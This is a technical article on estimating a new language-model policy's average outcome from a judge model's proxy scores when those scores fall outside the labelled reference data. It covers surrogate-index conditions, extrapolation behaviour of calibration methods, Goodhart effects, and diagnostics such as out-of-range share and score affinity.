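# Estimating a new policy's outcomes from a proxy score when its scores fall outside the reference data

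## The task: estimating a new policy's outcomes from a cheap score

Evaluating a system often means measuring an outcome that is slow or expensive to measure, such as whether a patient survives five years, whether a subscriber renews, or whether an expert finds an answer correct. Evaluators commonly take a cheap measurement on every case, measure the outcome itself on a few, and use those few to learn how to estimate the outcome from the cheap measurement. Medical statisticians have long studied this practice under the name of surrogate outcomes. It is now routine in evaluating language models, where the cheap measurement is usually a grade from another language model. The estimate depends on the cases measured both ways, and a new system can produce cheap measurements that none of those cases had.

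Suppose a company uses an assistant, a language model with fixed instructions, to answer customers' questions. The company wants to know how fully each answer solves the customer's problem. Its specialists can judge this, but they work slowly, so they rate only 1,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. A second language model grades the same answers from 0 to 10 at a small fraction of the price, and the team averages the specialists' ratings of the answers that received each grade. The team then builds a new assistant, has it answer 2,000 questions of the same kind, and grades those answers using only the second model. These figures are illustrative.

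| Grade | Old assistant's answers seen by specialists | Average outcome at that grade | Share of the new assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 6 | 400 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 7 | 200 | 0.68 | 25% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 9 | 0 | unknown | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | unknown | 10% |

Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state. A *policy* is a rule or system that produces outputs for given inputs, such as a language model with a fixed prompt. The old assistant is the *reference policy*, written π₀, and its replacement is the *new policy*, π′. The automatic grade is the *proxy score* S, and the model that gives it is the *judge*. The specialists' number is the *outcome* Y; an outcome that somebody has observed for a particular output is a *label*. The function f that turns a score into an expected outcome is the *calibration*. Here it is just the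 third column of the table, though teams more often fit a curve. What the company wants to know is the *policy value*, the average outcome if the policy handled the whole population of questions:

V(π′) = E[Y], with the outputs drawn from π′.

For the old assistant the labels give this average directly, and it is 0.59. For the new one there are no labels at all.

### The plug-in estimate

The obvious way forward is to run the new policy, score its outputs, pass each score through the calibration and average the results:

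V̂(π′) = (1/n) × [f(S₁) + f(S₂) + … + f(Sₙ)].

This is called the *plug-in estimate* because the prediction f(S) replaces the missing outcome. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which studies this use of language-model judges, calls it the Direct method and recommends it as the default.

In the example, grades 6, 7 and 8 contribute 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.74 = 0.489. The other 30% of the answers contribute 0.20 × f(9) + 0.10 × f(10), but there are no labels for estimating f(9) or f(10). Software will still produce values for both. If it repeats the last known average, 0.74, the estimate is 0.711, and a different curve would give a different estimate. The new assistant then looks about twelve points better than the old one, but almost a third of the 0.711 comes from the choice of curve rather than observed outcomes. That 30% is the *out-of-support mass*,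 the share of the new policy's outputs that fall where the reference data have no labels. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions would determine it given unlimited data of the same kind. More labels from the old assistant would make the estimate of f(7) more precise, but they would not help estimate f(9) if the old assistant never earns a 9.

Even inside the labelled range the plug-in estimate needs an assumption. Its error, apart from sampling noise, is

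V(π′) − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)],

where all the averages run over the new policy's outputs. The estimate is right on average exactly when the right-hand side is zero, a condition that goes by the name of *transport*. Suppose the new assistant's answers at grade 7 have an average outcome of 0.60 and not 0.68, perhaps because they are fluent in a way that the judge overrates. The plug-in estimate is then too high by 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.02, unless an error at some other grade happens to cancel it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), a comparison of estimators for experiments with delayed outcomes, puts the general point plainly: the method trusts the prediction model fully, so it is as efficient as possible when the model is right and inherits the model's bias when it is wrong.

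Calibration is well worth doing when transport holds. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and fitted a calibration to labelled answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They then applied it to answers from other policies, including a larger model and the same Llama model with a different prompt. A small OpenAI model served as judge, and the larger GPT-5, which costs about sixteen times as much, stood in for human experts. Calibration cut the typical error of the estimated policy value from 0.083 to 0.023 on a 0-to-1 scale. This result excludes a deliberately unhelpful policy, on which the calibration failed.

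In their results, 95% intervals that treated the fitted calibration as exact contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs. Redrawing the data many times, refitting the calibration on each redraw (the bootstrap) and correcting the estimate for bias raised that rate to between 93% and 99%. But this accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from having few labels. If the 1,000 labels include no grade 9, neither will any redraw of them. If the software always continues the curve flat, it will return nearly the same value for f(9) on every redraw, and the interval will be narrow even though nobody has checked that value.

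### The surrogate index and its conditions

The plug-in estimate is an application of the *surrogate index*, a method from economics. For example, a smaller school class may raise a pupil's lifetime earnings, which take decades to observe, while test scores are available much sooner. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining several such early outcomes into a single number, the expected long-term outcome given all of them. The method fits a formula for this number on a historical dataset that contains both early and long-term outcomes, then applies it to the early outcomes from the experiment. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), a survey of methods for policy evaluation, had already described the idea.

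The published version of *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on a job-training programme in California. The economists treated Riverside County as the experiment and withheld its long-term results. They used three other sites as the historical data and left out the record of who had received training there. Their estimate from six quarters of early outcomes came close to the programme's measured effect over nine years. Support was probably relatively easy to achieve here, because six quarters of being either employed or not allow only 64 patterns, and samples of job-seekers from three other Californian sites are likely to contain most of them.

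The method is valid under three conditions. W is the treatment, S is the early outcomes, X is the characteristics known beforehand, and P indicates whether a person belongs to the experimental sample (E) or the historical, observational one (O). The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

Unconfoundedness, W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E, requires that treatment in the experiment be as good as random among people with the same characteristics. Here Y(0) and Y(1) are a person's outcomes without and with the treatment, and S(0) and S(1) are the corresponding values of S. Every person must also have had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. A team that runs two assistants on the same questions meets this condition by design.

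Surrogacy, W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E, requires that once the early outcomes are known, knowing the treatment does not help predict the final outcome. It fails if small classes raise earnings through social skills that the tests do not measure.

Comparability links the experimental and historical samples through two conditions. The first, P ⊥ Y | S, X, means that people with the same early outcomes and characteristics have the same distribution of final outcomes in both samples. The second, overlap, requires φ(s, x) < 1 for every s and x, where φ(s, x) is the probability that a person with early outcomes s and characteristics x comes from the experiment. If φ(s, x) = 1, people with those values appear in the experiment but never in the historical data. Athey and colleagues describe overlap as requiring the experimental sample's support to be a subset of the historical sample's.

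For the two assistants, the historical sample is the 1,000 labelled answers and the experimental sample is the 2,000 graded but unlabelled ones. The unlabelled answers all come from a single policy, so there are no two groups to compare under surrogacy, and the estimate depends entirely on comparability. At grade 7 the pooled data contain 200 old answers and 500 new ones, so φ(7) is 0.71. It rises to 0.875 at grade 8 and is exactly 1 at grades 9 and 10. Comparability of outcomes is empty at those top two grades rather than false, because the historical data contain no outcomes there to compare with the new ones.

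In practice, this inequality is left out. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrogate index the modern standard for estimating long-term effects from short-term data. It defines comparability as sameness of the outcome distributions and does not mention support. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) does the same in its review of the method. The omission is understandable for employment records, but with a judge's grades it removes the condition most likely to fail.

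Comparability can also fail when the historical data cover every value of the surrogate, because the relation between surrogate and outcome can change. Athey and colleagues imagine an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases and learns the relation from informative advertisements. A clickbait advertisement then draws many clicks and sells nothing. The historical data include both people who clicked and people who didn't, but the prediction is still wrong. Similar failures seem to occur in real experiments. Hartog and colleagues examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and report violations of both surrogacy and comparability. The 2019 version of *The Surrogate Index* suggested that a well-aligned historical dataset would usually secure comparability, but the published version calls comparability a strong assumption that researchers rarely discuss. An evaluator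 with a new model has even less freedom to choose a well-aligned dataset, because the labels come from whichever model was in use before.

The original method estimates the average effect of a treatment. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) extended it to policies in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, where the policies were rules for deciding which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. They proved that, under the three conditions, any policy's value computed on the surrogate index equals its value on the true long-term outcome. At *The Boston Globe*, the policy they learned from predicted revenue did about as well as one learned from revenue they had waited to observe. Their proof justifies the plug-in estimate of V(π′), but only where the conditions hold.

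### Support in outputs and support in scores

The *support* of a distribution is the set of values it can produce. In practice, it means the region where the reference data have enough labels to average. *Overlap* is the region where both policies put probability. Discussions of model evaluation apply both terms to whole texts and to scores, which causes much confusion.

Output support requires that the reference policy could have written any answer the new policy might give to the same prompt. Landesberg and Narayan write this as π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π′(a | x) > 0, where x is the prompt and a the answer. Many language models technically meet this requirement because they give almost any string of words some tiny probability, but for an answer of several hundred words that probability is usually so small that no record of past outputs will ever contain it. Score support requires only that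 there are labelled outputs with the same scores as the new policy's answers. This is far easier to satisfy, because thousands of quite different answers can all earn a 7.

Which kind of support an evaluator needs depends on where the outputs come from. Someone who has only a log of the old policy's outputs must use them to stand in for the new policy's, typically by giving each an *importance weight*, the new policy's probability of the output divided by the reference policy's. This requires output support. In medicine or advertising there is often no alternative, because the evaluator hopes to avoid trying out the new policy. With language models, generating text is cheap and only the labels are expensive, so the team can run the new assistant and grade what it writes, even if the old assistant could not have written the same words.

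It still matters just as much whether anyone has labelled an answer with the same score. Landesberg and Narayan list the Direct method as needing no overlap, which is true of outputs but not of scores. In their discussion of limitations, they write that if a new policy pushes scores beyond the labelled range, the data no longer determine its policy value. They advise against reporting one until someone has labelled outputs in the uncovered region.

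Output support implies score support, because if the old policy can produce every text that the new one can, and the judge always gives the same text the same grade, then the old policy can also earn every grade that the new one can. But a finite sample can still miss rare grades. If an old assistant earns a 9 once in 5,000 answers, it has score support at 9, but a sample of 1,000 labelled answers will probably contain no 9s.

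Adding inputs to the calibration makes it more plausible that similar cases have similar outcomes, but it also makes similar cases harder to find. Landesberg and Narayan recommend adding the length of the answer, since judges tend to favour long answers whatever their quality, and in their tests this improved the ranking of policies. Athey and colleagues also argue that several surrogates together are more credible than one. But the overlap condition applies to all the inputs jointly. A new assistant may get grades that the old one also got, but with answers three times as long, and then no labelled answer has that combination of grade and length.

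New AI systems are especially likely to score outside the old range because developers often choose between versions by the judge's score, so the version they keep tends to score higher than its predecessor. Some of the increase may be real improvement, and some may come from length or flattery that the judge rewards. Without labels in the new score range, we can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

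## What a calibration says about scores it was never fitted on

Most fitting software returns a prediction for any score, even one far from any labelled score. The following example, again with illustrative figures, shows how much a decision can depend on those predictions. Suppose the company changes to a judge that gives scores anywhere between 0 and 1. The specialists have labelled answers from the reference policy whose scores range from 0.20 to 0.80. The calibration rises over this range to f(0.80) = 0.70, and the reference policy's value is 0.58. Of the new policy's answers, 70% score in the same range, with a mean calibrated outcome of 0.60. The other 30% score above 0.80, with a mean score of 0.90. The company wants to switch if the new policy's value exceeds 0.58.

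Write p for the out-of-support mass, here 0.30. The policy value then splits into two parts:

V(π′) = (1 − p) × μ_in + p × μ_out,

where μ_in is the mean outcome of the new policy's answers inside the labelled range and μ_out is the mean outcome of those above it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value in the same way when they evaluate it from records of an older policy, and they point out that the data identify only the contribution of the overlap region. In the example that contribution is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, provided that transport holds inside the labelled range. So V(π′) = 0.42 + 0.30 × μ_out.

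If the calibration stays flat at 0.70 above the highest labelled score, the estimated policy value is 0.63. If it keeps rising with a slope of 1, μ_out is 0.80 and the estimate is 0.66. Both estimates favour switching. But if the specialists would give these answers 0.40 on average, the policy value is 0.54 and switching makes the service worse. Switching improves the service only if μ_out is above 0.53, and the specialists haven't rated any answers in this score range.

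### Two worlds with the same data

Neither a better statistical method nor more labels from the old assistant can determine the mean outcome of answers scoring above 0.80, because the old assistant never produces such answers. Imagine two worlds in which both assistants earn the same scores and answers scoring up to 0.80 have the same outcomes, but answers above 0.80 have a mean outcome of 0.80 in one world and 0.40 in the other. The specialists' ratings follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. Khan and colleagues formalize this idea by counting a distribution as consistent with the true one if it matches on everything the evaluator observes, however much it differs on outcomes in the region without overlap.

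Anything an analyst computes from the data, such as a fitted curve or a significance test, therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If an estimator converges to one number as labels accumulate, it converges to the same number in both. The true values are 0.66 and 0.54, so that number must be wrong by at least 0.06 in one of the worlds, no matter how many labels are collected.

Requiring the curve to be smooth doesn't help either. If we subtract 300 × (s − 0.80)³ from the flat curve at every score s above 0.80, the two pieces join without a kink or a sudden change in curvature, but the curve falls from 0.70 to 0.40 by a score of 0.90. A larger coefficient would make it fall faster. To rule out such curves, an analyst has to make an extra assumption that limits how fast the curve can change beyond the labels.

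Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three kinds. An analyst may assume that one formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere, or that some property of the curve, such as never decreasing, carries over from the observed range. The analyst may also know the mechanism. Their example is the gravitational constant, which physicists can measure in a laboratory on earth and then use to predict the energy needed to launch a rocket into space. Nobody has a comparable law connecting a language model's grades to the quality of an answer, so evaluators rely on formulas and shape restrictions, often without deliberately choosing them.

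Checking the fit more carefully does not show whether the calibration holds for scores outside the reference data. Cross-validation hides some labels and tests how well a model predicts them, but the hidden labels all come from the reference policy, whose scores lie between 0.20 and 0.80. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) makes the same point for political science, where researchers often ask what would happen under conditions unlike any on record. It argues that far from the data there is no evidence with which to compare models, and that searching for a better model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question.

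### How common methods continue the curve

Landesberg and Narayan calibrate with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels in squared error. The usual algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, sorts the labelled outputs by score and starts with each output's own outcome as its fitted value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If the merged block is now lower than the value before it, the algorithm merges those too, and it stops once the values never decrease. For example, if four equal-sized groups of answers have mean outcomes of 0.50, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.70 in order of score, the algorithm merges the middle two, giving 0.50, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.70.

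Isotonic regression doesn't require the analyst to pick a formula. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which compares ten models on hospital cases, gives this as a reason for using it to bring three judge models' scores into line with an expert panel's. The panel had given 300 scores to the models' diagnoses and made 30 evaluations of the ward's own diagnoses. The paper also notes that calibration raised all the judges' scores, but the scale still ended at 5, so the scores ended up closer together. Differences among the best answers can shrink this way even when there are plenty of labels.

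Above the highest labeled score, isotonic regression has no labels to average. Every non-decreasing continuation fits the labels equally well, so a software setting determines the prediction at 0.90. By default, *IsotonicRegression* in the Python library scikit-learn returns "not a number" for such a score. The "raise" option stops with an error, and "clip" repeats the value at the nearest end of the range, which gives the flat fit and the estimate of 0.63.

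The value that clipping repeats is also unreliable. This fitted value is the largest average among the label with the highest proxy score, the labels with the two highest scores, the three highest, and so on. If the label with the highest score happens to be high by chance, it can set the value alone, and picking the largest average tends to make the value too high. In the example, clipping would apply that error to 30% of the new policy's answers.

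Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage version that combines score and answer length into one index with a flexible curve, converts the index to a rank, and fits the isotonic curve to the ranks. An answer whose index exceeds all the labelled ones gets the top rank and therefore the top fitted value, so the curve is again flat beyond the labelled range. Combining score and length can also hide extrapolation. If great length lowers the index, the index of a long answer with a score of 0.90 may fall within the labelled range, and the answer then receives an ordinary prediction even though no labelled answer had that score.

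A *linear* fit keeps the same slope above the range of the reference scores, so the mean score there is enough to compute the mean prediction. With a slope of 1 and a prediction of 0.70 at a score of 0.80, a mean score of 0.90 gives a mean prediction of 0.80. A *logistic* fit is linear in the log-odds of the outcome, so its predictions level off before they reach 1. If it has the same prediction and slope at 0.80, it predicts 0.79 at a score of 0.90.

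*Splines* join polynomial pieces end to end, and their predictions beyond the last piece depend on the boundary rule. Suppose the slope is 1 at a score of 0.80 and falling fast enough to reach zero at 0.90. If the software extends the last piece, the prediction at 0.90 is 0.75, and the curve turns downwards after that. A *natural* spline continues as a straight line from the boundary, and some programs hold the end value constant instead. These choices may make almost no difference to the fit between 0.20 and 0.80.

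A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown curve as random. The analyst supplies a prior mean, which is the prediction without data, and a rule for how strongly the curve's values at two scores are correlated. With the usual rules, the correlation fades with distance, so the prediction moves back toward the prior mean as the score gets farther from the labeled scores. Suppose the prior mean is the reference policy's 0.58, the curve's known value at a score of 0.80 is 0.70, and the correlation between that value and the one at 0.90 is 0.61. Using only the known value at 0.80, the prediction at 0.90 is 0.58 + 0.61 × (0.70 − 0.58), or about 0.65.

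| Method | What happens above 0.80 | Prediction at 0.90 | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic, clipped | stays constant | 0.70 | 0.630 |
| Linear | continues with slope 1 | 0.80 | 0.660 |
| Logistic | rises and levels off | 0.79 | 0.657 |
| Spline, last piece extended | rises, then turns down | 0.75 | 0.645 |
| Gaussian process | returns to the prior mean | 0.65 | 0.616 |

For the curved fits, the table treats all the out-of-range answers as scoring exactly 0.90.

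Neural networks, which a team might use to predict outcomes from many features at once, may behave like either the linear row or the Gaussian process row of the table, depending on the network. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that the predictions of simple networks built from ReLU units, a common piecewise-linear component, become linear almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often converge towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

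All five estimates in the table exceed 0.58, so an analyst who tried every method as a check would find that they agree on switching. If μ_out is 0.40, they are all wrong. King and Zeng warn that in this kind of sensitivity analysis, researchers vary the model within a convenient class, which usually leaves out some reasonable models that would change the conclusion. They also prove that if two models give the same prediction at some point in the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ in size, then at a distance d from that point their predictions differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × d. For the flat and the linear fit this is (0 + 1) × 0.10 = 0.10, exactly the gap between 0.70 and 0.80. This limits only the difference between the two fitted models, and the true curve can lie far from both.

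### Why the confidence interval stays narrow

A confidence interval should show the company that 30% of the estimate rests on no labels. With a flat fit it doesn't, because the only uncertainty the fit carries over from the labels is about the value at the end of their range.

Suppose the final block of the isotonic fit contains 100 labels whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of f(0.80) is then about 0.025, which contributes only 0.0075 to the uncertainty of the policy value after multiplying by p. If the in-range mean has a standard error of 0.01, which contributes 0.007, and the two errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.65. It excludes both the true value of 0.54 and the 0.58 at which the company would be indifferent. A hundred times as much data from the old policy would narrow the interval to about 0.628 to 0.632 without moving it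 closer to the true value.

As with the missing grade 9 earlier, the bootstrap doesn't help. No refitted curve drops to 0.40, because an isotonic curve can't decrease and no redraw contains a label above 0.80.

Intervals around a linear fit widen with distance from the mean score, because an error in the slope matters more further out. With 1,000 labels, a mean score of 0.68, and standard deviations of 0.12 for the scores and 0.25 for the outcomes around the line, the standard error of the prediction grows from 0.011 at a score of 0.80 to 0.017 at 0.90. The 95% interval at 0.90 is then roughly 0.77 to 0.83. This interval accounts for uncertainty in the slope, but it is calculated on the assumption that the line stays straight. King and Zeng point out that such an interval is correct if the model is correct, but far from the data there is little reason to believe the model.

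Pfister and Bühlmann simulate two datasets, one from a straight line and one from a curve. A linear regression fits both about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but it predicts well outside the observed range only for the first. They state that standard nonparametric intervals have no coverage guarantee outside that range. Their alternative, one of a family of methods that report worst-case bounds, assumes that the underlying curve is never steeper outside the range than inside it. The resulting intervals widen where the data don't determine the curve.

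A Gaussian process also gives wider intervals away from the data, which is an advantage over the flat fit. But the width depends on the prior variance and how quickly the correlation fades with distance, and the labels constrain both only through the curve's behaviour between 0.20 and 0.80. An analyst who thinks a collapse above 0.80 is plausible has to put that belief into the prior.

### High scores by chance and by optimisation

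Answers scoring 0.80 have a mean outcome of 0.70, so a mean outcome of 0.40 would be strange if the new assistant's answers were of the same kind and scored higher only by chance. It would be less strange if somebody had worked to raise the score.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers solve the customer's problem (Y = 1) and the other 800 don't (Y = 0). The judge gives a high score to half of the answers that solve the problem and, by mistake, to 5% of those that don't. Of the 100 + 40 = 140 answers with high scores, 71% solve the problem, so a calibration fitted on these answers would correctly put the expected outcome of a high-scoring answer at 0.71.

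Now the team has every answer reworded ten times and keeps the version with the highest score. Rewording changes the style but not whether the answer works, and the judge's errors are independent across versions. Nearly all of the 200 good answers get a high score at least once. Each bad answer does so with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, which adds about 321 more. The share of answers with a high score rises from 14% to 52%, but only 38% of those answers work. Exactly 200 customers still get a solution, so the service hasn't improved.

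The harm comes from giving the judge repeated chances to err while the answer's quality stays fixed. If the team drew ten unrelated answers, each with its own chance of being good, and picked one with a high score, that answer would still work 71% of the time, because selecting on the score alone doesn't change the outcomes at a given score. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Ten attempts at one hard question may all fail for the same reason, and then picking the best-scoring attempt is more like choosing among rewordings of one answer than among unrelated answers.

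These cases are instances of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes several mechanisms. In the *regressional* kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) regards the regressional kind as the easiest to handle, since Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score for its noise. A calibration makes this correction for the reference policy. *Embedded Agency* links the extremal kind to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers it harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates a further, *causal* kind with answer length. If length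 and quality go together only because informative answers are long, selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better.

Noise can change the shape of the curve even without any rewording. Suppose the score is the sum of the true quality and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, expected quality rises linearly with the score at every level, so a linear extrapolation is exactly right. Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, while quality has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold then falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error. Judges' scores have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply to them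 directly, but the same reasoning suggests how a curve can rise throughout the labelled range and fall beyond it. Labels at ordinary scores give little information about how often the judge makes rare, very large errors, so they are little help in predicting which shape the curve will take.

Noise of this sort pulls high-scoring answers back towards the average of all answers, but not below it. If μ_out fell to 0.58, the new policy's value would be 0.594, still slightly better than the old one's. The value could fall to 0.40 only if high-scoring answers were worse than average, for instance because the new assistant had learned to sound certain where the old one admitted doubt. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates these cases as a *weak* law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the real goal, and a *strong* law,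 under which it does harm. It proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one holds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal, which matters for judges because their mistakes may well depend on how good the answer is.

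## Measuring how much of the new policy lies outside the reference data

We can use the scores alone to count how many of the new policy's outputs have scores that don't appear in the old labelled data. For those outputs, we can't use the old labels to check whether the calibration holds. The table gives illustrative figures for the judge that scores from 0 to 1, with 1,000 labelled answers from the old assistant and 2,000 unlabelled answers from the new one.

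| Score | Labelled answers | Share of new answers | √(labelled share × new share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.30–0.40 | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.40–0.50 | 50 | 2% | 0.032 |
| 0.50–0.60 | 90 | 6% | 0.073 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 220 | 16% | 0.188 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 600 | 46% | 0.525 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 0 | 15% | 0 |

### The share outside the labelled range

The quickest check is the *out-of-range share*, the fraction of the n new outputs that score below the lowest labelled score, S_min, or above the highest, S_max:

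out-of-range share = (number of new outputs with S < S_min or S > S_max) / n.

Here 600 of the 2,000 new answers score above 0.80 and none score below 0.20, so the share outside the range is 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.32. A small sample can miss a small share; if none of 100 new answers falls outside the range, the true share could still be about 3%. The team can easily grade more answers to check.

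The share of new scores outside the labelled range also depends on the number of labels. Even if the new policy were identical to the old one, a new score would fall outside the range of m labelled scores with probability 2/(m + 1), assuming no ties, because each of the m + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. That probability is 0.2% with 1,000 labels and 3.9% with 50, the number Landesberg and Narayan had when they labelled 5% of 1,000 prompts.

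A single stray label can make the range much wider. Suppose the old assistant once earned a 0.97 and the specialists labelled that answer. If the new scores are spread evenly within each bin of the table, the out-of-range share drops from 30% to 4.5%, although there is only one label between 0.80 and 1.00. That label largely determines the predictions in that range. If its outcome is 1, scikit-learn's isotonic regression draws a straight line from 0.70 at a score of 0.80 to 1 at 0.97, and predicts 0.88 at a score of 0.90. If its outcome is 0, the algorithm merges it with the 100 labels in the last block and predicts 0.69. King and Zeng assume that analysts remove outliers before checking for extrapolation. They note that outliers can hide extrapolation, but that a check that finds it despite the outliers is more solid evidence.

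The range also doesn't show gaps in the middle. If the specialists had reviewed only answers that the judge scored from 0.20 to 0.40 or from 0.70 to 0.80, the range would be the same. The 24% of new answers between 0.40 and 0.70 would count as covered, even though most of them would have no label nearby. Such gaps usually cause less error than missing labels at the end of the range. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) gives the example of estimating how much foreign aid countries receive after two natural disasters in a year, using only countries that had one or three. If aid changes smoothly with the number of disasters, the amount after two probably isn't far outside the two known values, but the amount after four is much less certain.

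### The slope at the edge

The next thing to look at is whether the calibration is still rising where the labels end. Landesberg and Narayan call this *boundary flatness* and measure the slope of the fitted curve in the lowest and highest tenths of the labelled scores. At the upper edge, one can compute it as

slope = [f(S_max) − f(S₉₀)] / (S_max − S₉₀),

where S₉₀ is the score that 90% of the labelled outputs don't exceed. In the table, the top 100 labels lie between about 0.783 and 0.80. The linear fit from the previous section rises by 0.017 over that interval, so its slope is 1. The isotonic fit is constant there, because its last block contains exactly those 100 labels, so its slope is 0.

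The same labels therefore give a steep edge or a flat one depending on the fitting method, and we can't tell from the labels which is right. A straight line fitted to the top 100 labels alone would have a slope with a standard error of about 5, because the scores are so close together and the outcomes vary so much.

If the curve is steep at the edge of the reference data, its slope shows how much the choice between a flat and a linear continuation affects the estimated policy value. The two estimates differ by the out-of-range share times the slope times the mean distance past the edge, or 0.30 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.03. If the curve is flat at the edge, the two estimates agree, but the curve may still bend beyond it. The curve that fell to 0.40 in the previous section left the edge just as smoothly.

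### Testing the 5% gate

Landesberg and Narayan combine these two measures into a *gate*, a rule for when to withhold a result. By default, if more than 5% of the new scores are out of range and the calibration is flat at its edges, the evaluator may report rankings and bounds but not a policy value. Their software library, *CJE*, puts a "REFUSE-LEVEL" badge on policies whose scores fall outside the labelled range.

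The 5% threshold is based on the largest bias that out-of-range scores could cause. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so no prediction can be wrong by more than 1, and an out-of-range share of p can bias the policy value by at most p. This assumes that the calibration is right inside the range. Even if it is, 5% is too high for the threshold's purpose. Landesberg and Narayan set their default thresholds for evaluations with about 5,000 prompts that should detect differences of about 0.02, and a bias of 0.05 is two and a half times as large. A policy that is 0.02 worse than its rival could look 0.03 better and still pass.

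The worst-case bias is somewhat smaller if we know what the software predicts. If it predicts 0.70 for every score above the range, a 5% out-of-range share can make the estimate too high by at most 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, or too low by at most 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. To keep the bias within 0.02, the share must not exceed 0.02/0.70, or 2.9%. To keep it within 0.005, the limit is 0.7%. These limits allow for every out-of-range answer being worthless. If the mean outcome of those answers were 0.40, a 5% share would bias the estimate by only 0.015, which is just about acceptable for this evaluation. So 5% is defensible if the team is willing to assume that the mean wouldn't be much lower. Landesberg and Narayan advise tightening the thresholds when the stakes are high, or deriving them from the difference that the evaluation should detect.

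The gate blocks an estimate only if the edges are also flat. This condition is harder to defend, because it permits an estimate when the edges are steep. Clipping extends the curve as a flat line beyond the labels. That at least agrees with the nearest labels if the curve was already flat, but if the curve was steep, it is right only if outcomes happen to stop rising where the labels end.

In the example, the isotonic curve is flat at its edge and 30% of the scores are out of range, so the evaluator correctly withholds the estimate. If the last block had held only 50 labels and the curve had stepped up by 0.02 within the top tenth, the slope would be 1.2, and the evaluator could report a policy value with the same 30% out of range. It would be safer to refuse based on the out-of-range share alone, and to treat a steep edge as a reason for more caution.

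### Labels per bin and the affinity of the scores

Counting the labels in each score bin exposes both stray labels and gaps. If a bin holds n_b labels and their outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the bin's mean outcome is σ/√n_b. With σ = 0.25, 25 labels give a standard error of 0.05. A team that wants at least this precision can add up the new policy's share in all the bins with fewer than 25 labels:

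thinly covered share = Σ p_b(π′), over bins with n_b < 25,

where p_b(π′) is the share of new outputs in bin b. This is 30% in the table. The bin from 0.20 to 0.30 also has too few labels, but the new assistant has no answers there, so it doesn't count. The stray label at 0.97 leaves the result at 30%.

The worked example in the *CJE* documentation shows how checking the range of labelled scores differs from counting the labels within it. The example calibrates on ten labelled answers from one synthetic policy and applies the calibration to twenty answers from another. All twenty scores lie within the labelled range of 0.62 to 0.95, but four exceed 0.90, where there are only two labels. The program's summary includes a warning that the second policy uses the first policy's calibration.

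The result depends on bin width. Narrow bins contain few labels even where coverage is good, and in a wide bin all the labels may sit at one end. Even a bin with many labels doesn't guarantee that the relationship between score and outcome carries over to the new policy.

The *Bhattacharyya affinity* compares the two score distributions as a whole:

A_B = Σ √(p_b(π₀) × p_b(π′)).

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no bin. The last column of the table adds up to 0.82. Landesberg and Narayan require at least 0.85, so the new assistant narrowly fails this gate. Failing it leads to a warning rather than a refusal.

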